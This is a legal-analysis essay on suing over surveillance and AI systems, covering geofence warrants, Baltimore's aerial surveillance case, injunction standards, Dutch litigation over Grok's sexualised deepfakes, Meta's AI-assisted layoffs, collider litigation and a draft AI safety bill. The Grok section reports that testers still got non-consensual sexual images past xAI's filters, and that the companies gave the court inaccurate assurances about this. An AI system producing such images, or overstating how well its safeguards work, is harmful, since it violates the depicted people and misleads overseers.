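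*Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), a post on the University of North Carolina law blog NC Criminal Law, agrees with Alito about Chatrie's own prospects but notes that many other apps still collect locations. Its example is Starbucks, whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long the company keeps them. The ruling can apply to those apps because Kagan did not make it depend on 20 metres or 720 points. If she had, Google's next adjustment might have raised the whole question again.

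The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid, so nobody yet knows whether police can write a lawful geofence warrant. In Scientific American's *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*, the computer scientist Jason Hong calls a warrant "a pretty low bar", since judges approve most applications. The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson thinks the Court's reasoning could extend to networks of street cameras.

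### Planes over Baltimore

All three criminal cases began after the police had used the technology. In Baltimore, a group of residents sued before it was switched on.

The city's police had tried aerial surveillance in secret and dropped it after the press found out in August 2016. In December 2019 the police commissioner, Michael Harrison, announced a public version with the same contractor, Persistent Surveillance Systems of Ohio. The city approved the contract for the six-month pilot on 1 April 2020, and a private foundation paid for it.

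Each image covered about 32 square miles, and the cameras took one every second. The planes were to fly at least 40 hours a week and film around 90% of the city for an estimated twelve hours a day, weather permitting. The equipment could have done more, but the contract limited it to filming in daylight at a resolution of one pixel per person or vehicle, so people appeared as dots.

When police were investigating a murder, shooting, armed robbery or carjacking, the contractor's analysts found the dots representing people at the scene and followed them backwards and forwards in time. A report could show where those people had been, whom they met and where the people they met went. The contract also let the analysts link the images to street cameras, gunshot detectors and licence plate readers. Harrison told the city that the contractor would delete unanalysed images after 45 days.

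The claimants included Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle, a community group, and Erricka Bridgeford, an activist who visits the scenes of shootings soon after they happen. They argued that the programme searched the whole city without a warrant. Judge Richard Bennett heard their request for an interim order within days, on a record of fewer than 100 pages. He refused it on 24 April, a week before the flights began.

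### What a dot can reveal

Bennett found that the planes could follow people only for short periods. People appeared in the images as anonymous dots, and the planes did not fly at night, so analysts would lose track of everyone at dusk. A Fourth Circuit panel upheld his decision by two votes to one in November 2020. The claimants asked the full court to rehear the case, *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, and in June 2021 it ruled for them by eight votes to seven. Chief Judge Roger Gregory held that Bennett had misunderstood what the programme could do.

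Gregory relied partly on a 2013 study of phone-mast records from about 1.5 million people over 15 months, in which four randomly chosen points were enough to pick out 95% of them. He went too far in treating it as irrelevant that the points came from phones and not planes. Picking out one record among 1.5 million does not reveal whose it is. The study's data also already linked the points from each phone, whereas an analyst who loses track of a dot in the aerial images at dusk must work out which dot is the same person the next morning.

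He had a better argument, based on people's habits. Most people start and end the day at home, so an analyst can follow a dot to a house in the evening and track whoever leaves it in the morning. Police can then use plate readers and their own records to find out who lives there. This would work well for a man who lives alone, but much less well for someone in a block of flats.

Evidence of what the analysts had done emerged only after Bennett's ruling. The police had asked the Policing Project at New York University to audit the pilot's effect on civil liberties. According to the audit, analysts had watched the home of a suspect's mother over two days and tracked those who came and went, and had followed one vehicle over three days and eleven stops. The police replied that when they told the courts the planes could not track people over several days, they had meant without interruption.

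The auditors also found that the contractor had kept every image for the first three months. After that, it kept all of a day's images whenever they were relevant to a police request, as they were on most days. The contract set a 45-day retention period but neither required the contractor to delete images afterwards nor gave a procedure for doing so. The police had repeated the 45-day figure to the city and the courts.

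Gregory said he did not rely on the audit, because it was not in the trial record. Judge Harvie Wilkinson, dissenting, objected that the majority had replaced a trial judge's findings with its own "common sense" and ruled without a firm factual basis. A trial would have established how the planes were used, whether the police kept to the limits, and how well dots could be tracked from day to day.

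The audit supports Gregory's account of what the analysts could do and Wilkinson's view that waiting would produce better evidence. But that evidence existed only because the police had filmed most of the city for months, which the claimants had wanted to prevent.

### Planes that had stopped flying

By the time the full court heard the case, the programme had ended. The last flight was on 31 October 2020, five days before the panel ruled. A mayor who opposed the flights took office in December, the police and the contractor deleted most of the images in January, and the city ended the contract on 3 February 2021. The next day the city's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the appeal.

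They argued that the case was moot, meaning that a federal court can no longer give the claimant any useful relief. A claimant must have standing when a case begins, but mootness can end the case later. Even a small remaining interest is enough for the case to continue.

The police still had 14.2% of the images, about 950,000, along with reports on some 200 criminal cases, 150 of them open. The claimants had asked for an order against "collecting or accessing" images, and Gregory held that the court could still bar access. If the claimants had asked only for the planes to stop flying, they would probably have lost on this point.

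American courts also make exceptions for defendants who stop just long enough to escape a ruling, and for disputes that would always end before a court could decide them. Wilkinson thought neither exception applied, because Baltimore had stopped after an election and the trial judge could still hear the rest of the case. Gregory did not need the exceptions, but he noted that no law prevented the city from restarting the program. Asked whether a restart was possible, the city's lawyer had answered, "Not under this Mayor." Harrison had called the program doubtful two months before he announced it.

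Wilkinson's strongest point was that the order would achieve little. Gregory accepted that the police could keep the images and pass them to prosecutors or defence lawyers. The claimants gained little beyond a precedent, but it binds federal courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas.

A claim for damages avoids most of this, because money can compensate for past harm. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), the Supreme Court held that even a claim for nominal damages, which can be a single dollar, keeps alive a case about a completed violation. Anyone who challenges a six-month pilot should therefore consider claiming nominal damages as well as seeking a court order. Baltimore's claimants sued before the first flight and twice asked the appeals court to hurry, but the panel still ruled after the last flight.

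### Bacteria on a potato field

In the early 1980s Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to protect crops from frost. Some bacteria that live on plants help ice to form. The scientists had altered the genes of such bacteria to prevent this, and hoped the new strain would displace the natural one on potatoes, tomatoes and beans. Putting the new strain on crops would have been the first authorised release of genetically engineered organisms into the open environment.

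The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, had to approve the test because the university received NIH funding. The NIH's advisory committee first backed the proposal by seven votes to five, with two abstentions. After the scientists cut the number of sites from six to one, the committee approved it by 19 votes to none. Environmental groups sued, and on 18 May 1984, a week before the test was due to begin, a trial judge blocked it.

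In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit upheld that order. Federal law requires agencies to examine the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. The judges searched the record for any discussion of what would happen if the bacteria spread and found one sentence, which the reviewer had copied almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. It stated that very few live bacteria would be carried away and that natural processes would limit their survival. Nobody had asked what the surviving bacteria might do, even though NIH's own 1976 environmental study had warned that a dangerous organism could multiply and that ending the experiments would not stop it.

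The university pointed out that similar bacteria already lived in nature and that a chemically altered strain had caused no trouble in use. The judges replied that the scientists' own proposal had promoted the new strain as more stable and better able to compete than the chemically altered one. A company could face the same reply if it advertises a new AI model as far more capable than the previous one, then defends it in court with the previous model's safety tests.

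The court did not find that the bacteria were dangerous. Judge George MacKinnon, who agreed with the result, understood why the scientists had voted 19 to 0, since the bacteria were nearly the same as those already living there. He criticised the claimants for raising their objections in court after ignoring NIH's invitation to comment, which denied NIH the chance to answer and delayed the research.

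The judges also lifted the trial judge's ban on NIH approving any other release, because NIH could still assess each experiment properly. Three months later, another judge held that the Army need not assess tests that it might run in a planned laboratory in Utah. According to Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Weinberger* (1985), the Army had "contemplated" the tests but not proposed them, so any assessment would have been too speculative. Under this law, courts wait for a definite plan, whereas in *Kyllo* the Supreme Court took into account devices that police did not yet have.

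An agency's assessment could also be enough for a court to let a test go ahead. In 1986 a judge upheld a permit for the company Advanced Genetic Sciences to test altered bacteria outdoors, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). The judge found that the Environmental Protection Agency had followed the required procedure and had reasonably waived some of the data.

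### When it helps to call something an experiment

Baltimore's police and NIH were both defending a first trial of something new. Wilkinson thought the programme in Baltimore, which had 335 murders in 2020, "deserved a try". He cited the old argument that American states and cities should be free to act as laboratories, and he feared that other cities would stop trying new ideas against violent crime. Gregory gave the programme's trial status no weight, since a search without a warrant is unlawful however long the programme has been running.

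Calling a system a trial helps a deployer most when the deployer can undo what it has done. In Baltimore, the police could ground the planes and delete the images, although they kept those tied to investigations. Bacteria can't be recalled once they are released. A limited area, a fixed end date and outside evaluators make it easier for a judge to let a trial run, and Baltimore's had the last two. These safeguards help the deployer more at the interim stage, when the claimant has little evidence and the judge must consider the harm a delay would cause.

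Calling a system a trial no longer helps the deployer when the law requires it to investigate before it starts. Under the rules in *Heckler*, highly uncertain or unknown risks were a reason for a fuller study, so NIH had to do more when a technique was newer. The judges cited *Baltimore Gas*, but the nuclear regulators in that case had been open about their doubts, while NIH had not addressed the main uncertainty about its experiment. The appeal judges in Edward Bridges's case similarly refused to relax the equality duty, even though the police were running a trial.

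A deployer also weakens its case if it learns nothing about the disputed point. Baltimore's pilot did work as an experiment in this respect, because the city had asked outside researchers to study crime, public opinion and civil liberties. South Wales Police, however, deleted the facial data they would have needed to check for bias. The people being watched in both places also faced real consequences. In Baltimore, police used the images in about 200 investigations.

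### Thin evidence, then old evidence

Someone who sues before a system's pilot begins must rely mostly on contracts, promises and studies of similar systems. Waiting gives them better evidence, but by then the system may have ended or changed. The *Kyllo* ruling came nine years after the scan, and the *Chatrie* ruling came seven years after the robbery.

Frequent updates to AI models make this worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a benefits office uses a language model to process 1,000 claims a week and that the supplier replaces the model every four weeks. No version handles more than 4,000 claims. If a version makes no serious error in *n* claims, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*, because

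(1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05

For 4,000 claims, that limit is about 1 in 1,300. If the true error rate is 1 in 10,000, each version has a 67% chance of showing no errors, yet over a year the office would still treat about five people wrongly. The office could combine the results from all versions to reach 52,000 claims, but that assumes the updates made no difference, which the parties often dispute.

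Small updates can also matter. London's police probably cut their false alerts by raising the score needed for an alert, without any new software.

The deployer or its supplier usually decides when to update, and can remove a fault after someone sues, as xAI did when it changed the safeguards on its chatbot Grok. Courts do not want to discourage repairs, and American federal rules generally bar a claimant from using a later fix to prove that the earlier version was defective. But if the repair ends the case, no court rules on the version that did the harm, and the supplier remains free to undo the repair.

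Claimants can reduce the problem by choosing complaints that an update will not fix. Gregory and Kagan both objected to the power to search back through records of everybody's movements, an objection that sharper cameras or a new app would not remove. A complaint about an error rate may last only until the next version. The London judges who upheld the police's facial recognition policy saw no reason to reassess how intrusive the technology was without evidence that it had changed since 2020, so a claimant who says a system has become more powerful must bring proof of that.

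When a case does depend on errors, a judge can order the deployer to keep the old version, its settings and a log of which version produced each result. An expert can then run the old and new versions on the same examples and measure the difference. This is fairly easy when the software runs on a police force's own computers. It is harder when the deployer rents a model over the internet, because the deployer has no copy and the supplier may retire the old version. The claimant then needs an order that also binds the supplier, and needs it before the next update.

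## Deciding whether to stop a system before harm is proved

A trial can take years, so a claimant who expects a system to do serious damage before it ends can ask for an interim order to stop the system. The judge must then decide on whatever evidence the parties can gather in a few days or weeks. Refusing the order may let the damage happen, and granting it may halt a lawful and useful system. American judges have used two tests, which lead to opposite results when a disaster is unlikely but would be enormous.

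### Likely harm, or harm times probability

*Winter v. NRDC* (2008) concerned 14 exercises that the US Navy planned off Southern California between 2007 and 2009. The Natural Resources Defense Council said the Navy's sonar could deafen whales and drive them ashore. A trial judge ordered precautions, such as switching off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The appeals court upheld the order, reasoning that a claimant with a strong case only has to show a "possibility" of irreparable harm. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court, called that standard too lenient. He reasoned that an interim order is an extraordinary remedy, so the claimant must show that irreparable harm is likely.

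The justices then decided the case on a different ground, holding that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm even if the whales would suffer. A similar balancing later went against Anthropic in Washington. The requirement that harm be "likely" now defeats most claims about improbable disasters, but it did not decide *Winter* itself. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, pointed out that judges had long used a sliding scale, accepting less likely harm when the claimant's case was very strong, and she did not think the majority had ruled that out. Appeals courts still disagree about how far judges may use this approach, but they generally require irreparable harm to be at least likely.

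The best-known version of the sliding scale comes from a contract dispute over surgical staplers, *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). Judge Richard Posner, a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, wrote that a judge should make whichever choice has the lower expected cost of error. She should grant the order if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where

- P is the probability that the claimant will win at trial;
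- Hp is the irreparable harm to the claimant if the judge refuses the order and the claimant was right;
- Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants the order and the claimant was wrong.

Posner's formula compares the expected harm from wrongly refusing an injunction with the expected harm from wrongly granting one. He thought it only described what judges already did. Judge Luther Swygert, dissenting, doubted that a formula would help and expected lawyers to dress up their arguments with numbers.

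Suppose, with invented figures, that a company is about to release an AI model and a claimant says that somebody will use it to cause a disaster. The disaster would cost $500 billion and has a 2% chance of happening before trial, so Hp is $10 billion. Waiting for the trial would cost the company $2 billion, which is Hd. The claimant has a 30% chance of winning. In billions of dollars:

P × Hp = 0.3 × 10 = 3

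(1 − P) × Hd = 0.7 × 2 = 1.4

A judge using Posner's formula would grant the order, but a judge following *Winter* would refuse it because a 2% chance of harm is not "likely". The claimant's 30% chance of winning would usually be too low as well.

The formula seems better suited to catastrophes, since nobody could pay $500 billion in compensation afterwards, but its result depends on a number that nobody can measure.

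| Chance of the disaster | Hp | P × Hp | Order, if (1 − P) × Hd is 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.15 | Refuse |
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 0.75 | Refuse |
| 1% | 5 | 1.5 | Grant |
| 2% | 10 | 3 | Grant |

The decision whether to stop the system changes when the estimated chance of disaster crosses about 0.93%. A new kind of model has no past disasters to count, so two honest experts could easily put the chance at 0.5% and 2%, on opposite sides of that threshold.

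The calculation also depends on what the 2% describes. If it is the expert's overall estimate, and the disaster can happen only if the claimant is right about the model, then it already allows for the chance that the claimant is wrong. Multiplying by 0.3 would discount for that chance twice, and the left side should be $10 billion. The company, in turn, could point out that Hp should include only the harm that the order would prevent. If a rival is about to release an equally capable model, stopping this one may prevent very little harm.

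American federal rules require a claimant seeking to stop a system before harm is proved to post a bond, which covers the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be a mistake. Judges often set a token sum for public-interest groups, but no campaign group could pay a bond anywhere near $2 billion.

### Grok and the undressed strangers

Around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users of X could edit any picture on the platform with Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. People used it to remove the clothes from photographs of strangers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, roughly three a second, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

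Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, wrote to xAI and X on 4 February demanding that they stop, and got no answer. It thought regulators were moving too slowly (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*), so it started summary proceedings, in which a Dutch judge can give a provisional ruling within weeks if the claimant has an urgent interest and the claim is plausible enough. It served its summons on 24 February, and the hearing was on 12 March.

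The companies replied on 6 March. Their lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still allowed sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent, and cited safeguards the companies had added in January.

| Date in 2026 | Safeguard | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Stronger filters against sexualised images of children | The companies had not tested requests that stated a child's age |
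| 9 January | Image generation for paying users only | Offlimits said in March that free accounts could still produce illegal images |
| 14 January | Measures to stop Grok's account on X from putting real people in revealing clothes | *The Guardian* could still make and post such videos on 16 January |
| 20 January | Tighter limits on sexualised images of real people | Offlimits could still make one on 9 March |

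Lawyers for the two sides met on 9 March. Offlimits said its tests showed that the safeguards did not work but gave no details, and the companies' lawyers wrote the same day to ask which account and tool it had used, and for the exact wording, the dates and the results. After the meeting, Offlimits tested Grok again. It uploaded a photograph of a real person, and Grok returned a video placing that person in a sexualised setting without checking that the person had agreed. Offlimits also obtained images of a fictional young person whom it described as a minor. It sent its examples to the companies on 11 March, the day before the hearing.

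The judge, E.A. Messer, gave her decision on 26 March. In the judgment, Amsterdam District Court (2026), she found several problems in the companies' defence:

- They said it was impossible to generate child abuse material with Grok, but also that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance.
- They said the January measures covered Grok inside X and on its website, which left the separate Grok app unexplained.
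- They denied that Grok could make such images of real people on the very day that Offlimits made one.
- They had not tested requests giving a child's age, because the law forbids it, so they had little basis for saying that such requests always failed.

The companies also said they had repeated Offlimits' requests and that Grok inside X refused them, but the judge held that this did not remove the doubt. Her reasoning is statistically sound because image generators give varying results, so the same request may fail once and succeed the next time. If a filter stops 95% of attempts, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). A company may also have changed the filter between the two sets of tests. A single success disproves the claim that something is impossible, which even a hundred refusals cannot prove. Small gaps also matter at scale. If users made 270,000 attempts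 a day, about the number of images Grok produced daily in early January, a filter that stopped 99.9% of them would still let 270 through.

xAI had some cause for complaint, since it received the examples a day before the hearing. But it had received the original demand five weeks earlier and let a month pass before answering.

Messer barred xAI from using Grok's undressing function to make or spread sexual images of people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. She also barred it from making or distributing in the Netherlands anything that Dutch law treats as child sexual abuse material. xAI had to confirm in writing how it had complied, and Jahangir gives the deadline as ten working days after service. It would owe €100,000 for each day of breach, up to €10 million. X's Irish company may not offer Grok on the platform while Grok breaks either ban. The order against X's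 American company covers only the ban on undressing people who live in the Netherlands, because a Dutch court has no jurisdiction over images of fictional people abroad. Both X companies face the same daily penalty and cap as xAI, so the three could owe up to €30 million in total.

Offlimits (2026) argued that the order in effect applies worldwide, because Grok does not check where the people in the pictures live.

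### Why doubt was enough in Amsterdam

The judge had provisional proof that the video unlawfully used somebody's personal data, and good reason to expect more breaches. She had less evidence about the images of the fictional young person. She could not tell whether the person was a minor and left the legal status of the images open, but she still granted the second ban because she doubted that the safeguards worked. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, also traces the finding of urgency to this justified doubt.

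The companies also agreed that Grok should not produce such images and said it no longer could. The judge observed that if this was true, they would never have to pay a penalty. On that account, the harm the order would do to the defendants (Posner's Hd) was close to zero, so even a modest probability that the plaintiff would win (P) would justify it.

The companies themselves say nobody can guarantee that a filter will catch everything. A single failure could therefore cost them €100,000 a day, and removing the function may be the only safe way to comply. A more candid company would have described how often its filter failed and argued about whether a total ban was proportionate, but it would also have had to admit that people were still being harmed.

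xAI argued too that users made the images and that Grok was only their tool. The judge answered that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is liable for them. This spared her another contested question, since an order to stop something does not depend on who must pay for it.

Offlimits also had an advantage over most claimants in earlier cases, because it could test the system with an ordinary account and needed neither the code nor an expert on image generators.

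### Layoffs that money could repair

In July 2026, 26 Meta employees asked an American federal judge to stop their layoffs, but they had no comparable access to the system they were challenging. Meta had announced in April that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. The employees said Meta had used AI tools to help choose whom to lay off. They said the tools scored productivity from keystrokes, screen content, emails and browser history, and tracked how much each person used AI. Wiessner reported for Reuters that, according to the employees, Meta kept the tools running while people were on medical or parental leave, which lowered their scores.

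Meta responded that people had made the layoff decisions. Linh Doan, a human resources director, swore that business leaders had used neutral criteria such as job level, past performance ratings and tenure, and that AI had not selected anyone. On 17 July, after four days with the case, Judge William Orrick found that the claimants had raised serious questions but had not shown that they were likely to win. The sworn statements conflicted, and the claimants had not yet had a chance to test Meta's account, according to *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026).

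The federal appeals court for the western states lets claimants who raise no more than "serious questions" obtain an order only if irreparable harm is likely and the balance of hardship tips sharply their way. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* lists the five harms the employees named.

| Harm | Could money repair it later? |
|---|---|
| Loss of health insurance from the employer | Yes |
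| Loss of protected leave | Yes |
| Loss of shares that had not yet vested | Yes |
| Loss of the chance to reverse the layoffs once they were final | Yes |
| Loss of visa and immigration status | Probably not |

Barbara Cowan, one of the claimants' lawyers, had told Orrick that "there's no do-over for bonding with a new baby". The objection is fair, because back pay does not return the weeks of leave. But American courts have long held that damages are normally the remedy for losing a job, and he followed them.

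Orrick viewed the immigration harm differently. Four claimants held visas that Meta sponsored and would have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. He wrote that this harm was "more than mere 'speculation'" and probably irreparable. He still refused the emergency order, but he told Meta to explain by 23 July "how and why" it had selected those four (Chowdhury, 2026, *Meta layoffs put four employees on visa at risk of leaving US*). This was a useful middle course because he used the threat of an order to obtain from Meta, within six days, the evidence he lacked.

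At a hearing on 24 August, the judge said that the record still did not persuade him that the claimants were likely to win, and that they were unlikely to get a longer-lasting order (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). Meta's employment contracts send such disputes to private arbitrators, who can consider the claimants' request for an independent audit of the layoff decisions. A court may therefore never rule on whether AI chose the claimants for layoff.

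Under the *Winter* test, a claimant must show that irreparable harm is likely. Losing a job was certain but did not meet the test because money could repair it. The invented disaster would have been irreparable, but it was too unlikely. Claimants who fear a catastrophe can try to meet the test by pointing to costs they already have to bear, such as the price of new defences, but money can usually repair those too.

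### Modified alfalfa

Some farmers tried this argument in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), with partial success. Monsanto had genetically modified alfalfa, a hay crop, to survive its weedkiller Roundup. In 2005 the Department of Agriculture allowed anyone to plant it without first doing a full environmental study. Conventional growers feared that bees would carry the pollen into their fields and that they would lose customers who wanted unmodified seed.

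The trial judge, Charles Breyer, held that the department had broken the law. By then more than 3,000 farmers had planted about 220,000 acres. He let them keep their crop but banned almost all new planting until the department finished the study. He rejected the department's proposal to allow planting under conditions such as minimum distances from other growers' seed fields.

The Supreme Court held that the growers had standing without proving contamination, because a substantial risk of it already forced them to test their crops and take precautions. But it lifted the ban by seven votes to one. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a judge may not presume that a project must stop just because an agency skipped an environmental study. Some judges had come close to presuming this, and the missing study was the main reason the D.C. Circuit had halted the altered-bacteria test in the 1980s. Under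 *Geertson*, claimants must show that they themselves are likely to suffer irreparable harm, and the growers could not show that every form of limited planting was likely to cause them such harm. The department might, for instance, have allowed the crop only in places far from their farms.

Justice John Paul Stevens, the lone dissenter, thought the ban reasonable. The trial judge had evidence that the gene had already spread in some fields and that the department could not police its own conditions. A later survey supports his worry about spread. In 2011 and 2012, researchers led by Stephanie Greene of the Department of Agriculture searched roadsides in seed-growing areas and found the altered gene at about a quarter of the places where alfalfa was growing wild.

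Despite the vote against them, the growers kept the part of Breyer's decision that cancelled the department's approval. Planting the crop without approval was illegal, so it stayed off the market until the department finished the study and approved it again in January 2011. Alito said that cancelling the approval could be enough and that the judge should not have added a ban. American law requires no such approval for most AI systems, so a judge can stop a release only by issuing an order.

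### The collider that might destroy the Earth

Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva to smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. A few critics feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a strange form of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. Either harm would have been irreparable, but no court ever decided how likely it was.

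In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a former radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a writer, sued the US Department of Energy, CERN and others in Hawaii to stop work on CERN's Large Hadron Collider until the American government had studied its safety. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case in September, shortly after the first beam went round. The environmental law the plaintiffs relied on applies only to "major federal actions", and she found that the collider wasn't one because the United States had paid $531 million of a total of about $5.8 billion and didn't control the project. She recognised that the scientific dispute mattered to people other than physicists, but she had no jurisdiction to consider it.

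Wagner appealed and lost in August 2010. The appeals judges held that a speculative fear of future harm gave him no standing. They added that even if the collider destroyed the Earth, the government's failure to write an environmental study would not be the cause, because CERN ran the collider and the government could not stop it. Their reasoning about causation is correct, but it leaves open which court could have heard his case.

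A German woman living in Zurich argued that the state's duty to protect life required Germany, a member of CERN, to vote against the experiments there. The Federal Constitutional Court refused her complaint in February 2010. It held that she had to explain coherently how the harm could occur, and that general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough. She also had to engage with the physicists' counterarguments at their own scientific level. The size of the feared harm did not excuse her from this, because otherwise anyone could block any research by predicting a severe enough disaster.

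The best defence of a minimum standard like *Winter*'s is that, under a formula that multiplies probability by harm, a claimant can always make up for a tiny probability by describing a bigger disaster. The difficulty with the German court's standard is that few people outside the field can meet it, and nearly everyone in the field wanted the machine to run.

Judges usually deal with hard science by weighing rival experts or deferring to established ones. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson argued that neither method works well for the risks of the Large Hadron Collider. A judge cannot follow the physics closely enough to choose between the experts, and the people qualified to assess the risk belonged to a community whose careers and research depended on the collider. Even honest experts make mistakes and share assumptions with their colleagues.

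Johnson proposed that the judge examine how the experts had reached their assurance, which a lawyer can do, but he did not conclude that she should stop the machine. She would ask how well tested the underlying theory is, whether the calculations could be wrong, who did the safety work, and what pressures they were under. He pointed out that the assurances had changed. A 2003 safety study for CERN relied on the prediction that tiny black holes would evaporate at once, though nobody had observed this. After critics questioned that prediction, physicists also argued in 2008 that cosmic rays strike dense stars with more energy than the collider can produce, and that those stars still exist.

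A change like this suggests that physicists were confident before they had a good argument, but the critics also prompted them to find a much better one, as critics in science should. Johnson's questions are therefore more useful for judging how much to trust an assurance than for judging whether it is true. They could also be used against almost any specialised field, since specialists usually want their work to go ahead.

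Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg put a similar worry into mathematical form in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the collider as an example:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

where "sound" and "flawed" describe the safety argument. Suppose the argument puts the risk at one in a billion if it is sound. Suppose too that one such argument in a thousand turns out to be flawed, and that in those cases the risk is one in 10,000. The total is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the official figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. Multiplied by the seven billion people then alive, it comes to 700 expected deaths instead of seven. These numbers are invented, but the lesson holds for any very small risk estimate. A judge should ask how often arguments of that quality fail, because the estimate cannot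 be more reliable than the argument.

### A bill that would ask judges about catastrophe

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The government could block the release or use of an AI model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the companies and their models, and would have 72 hours to report any such risk they found. A federal judge, not an agency, would have the power to halt a model, according to BagheeraAltered's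 cybersecurity newsletter *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026).

This would remove several obstacles that stopped Wagner. The government would have the right to sue, and it would have an evaluator's report instead of a layman's reading of the physics. But the judge would still have to decide what "imminent" means. The hypothetical release, with its 2% chance of a $500 billion disaster, far exceeds the bill's threshold for damage. If "imminent risk" means that people will be exposed to the danger as soon as the company releases the model, the judge could block the release. If it means that the disaster itself must be about to happen, the government would probably lose, as a private claimant would under *Winter*.

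Johnson's question about who produced the assurance would also arise. The companies could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. That condition removes the most direct financial incentive to favor the company, but an evaluator who wants next year's contract may still be reluctant to stop a release.

Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. This is plausible because the test for blocking a model uses the word "only", and a company could argue that Congress had ruled out every other ground. Hashim also feared that passing a weak law now would prevent a stronger one as the risks grow.

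There is a serious argument for involving a judge, because officials could otherwise ban a model on evidence as thin as the Pentagon's memo about Anthropic. But the law can require a judge's review without requiring proof of imminent catastrophe. For instance, Congress could let an agency suspend a release immediately and require it to justify the suspension to a judge within days.

Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the draft followed the policy framework the company had been promoting since June, and described its proposals as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The draft would also override some state laws on AI. Anthropic had written in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that any override should be "surgical". After the backlash, it conceded that the draft's wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked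 AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

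## Proving that a system caused harm, in claims for damages

If no one stops an AI system before it injures people, they can sue for damages. The judge no longer has to predict the harm, but the claimants must prove every link between the system and their injuries.

| What the claimant must prove | What it means | Where experts tend to clash |
|---|---|---|
| Defect or negligence | The product was less safe than the law requires, or its maker was careless | What users expected, and what safer designs existed at the time |
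| General causation | This kind of product can cause this kind of harm | Whether studies show a cause or only an association |
| Specific causation | It did cause this person's harm | What would have happened without it |
| Damage | The claimant suffered a loss, and its size | Diagnosis, future care, lost earnings |

In a car crash, general causation is usually obvious and the parties argue about the other steps, but in cases of depression or suicide they argue about general causation too.

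A claimant with no expert usually loses early. Robyn Wilson-Wolf said her Tesla's touchscreen froze and made her crash in 2022, but according to the accident report, the car had hydroplaned. A New York federal judge dismissed her suit in January 2026 because she had no expert evidence that the screen had failed or caused the crash, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Defeats Suit Alleging Frozen Touch Screen Caused Accident* (2026).

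### A dropped phone in Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida. He had turned on Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

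McGee admitted he had not been looking and settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. In her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida let two claims, defective design and failure to warn, go to trial.

Florida law allows an injury to have several causes. The claimants had to show that a defect was, more likely than not, a "substantial factor" in the crash. They could prove the defect by showing that the car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, without showing that anyone had a better design.

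| Alleged defect | Claimants' evidence | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for | The manual said to use its steering only on highways and limited-access roads, and the car's GPS could tell what kind of road it was on | Industry guidance left the choice of road to the driver |
| It monitored drivers poorly | It sensed pressure on the steering wheel, not where the driver was looking | It gave repeated warnings, and McGee knew that he was responsible |
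| It neither warned him nor braked | The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe | McGee was pressing the accelerator, and no 2019 car would have stopped |

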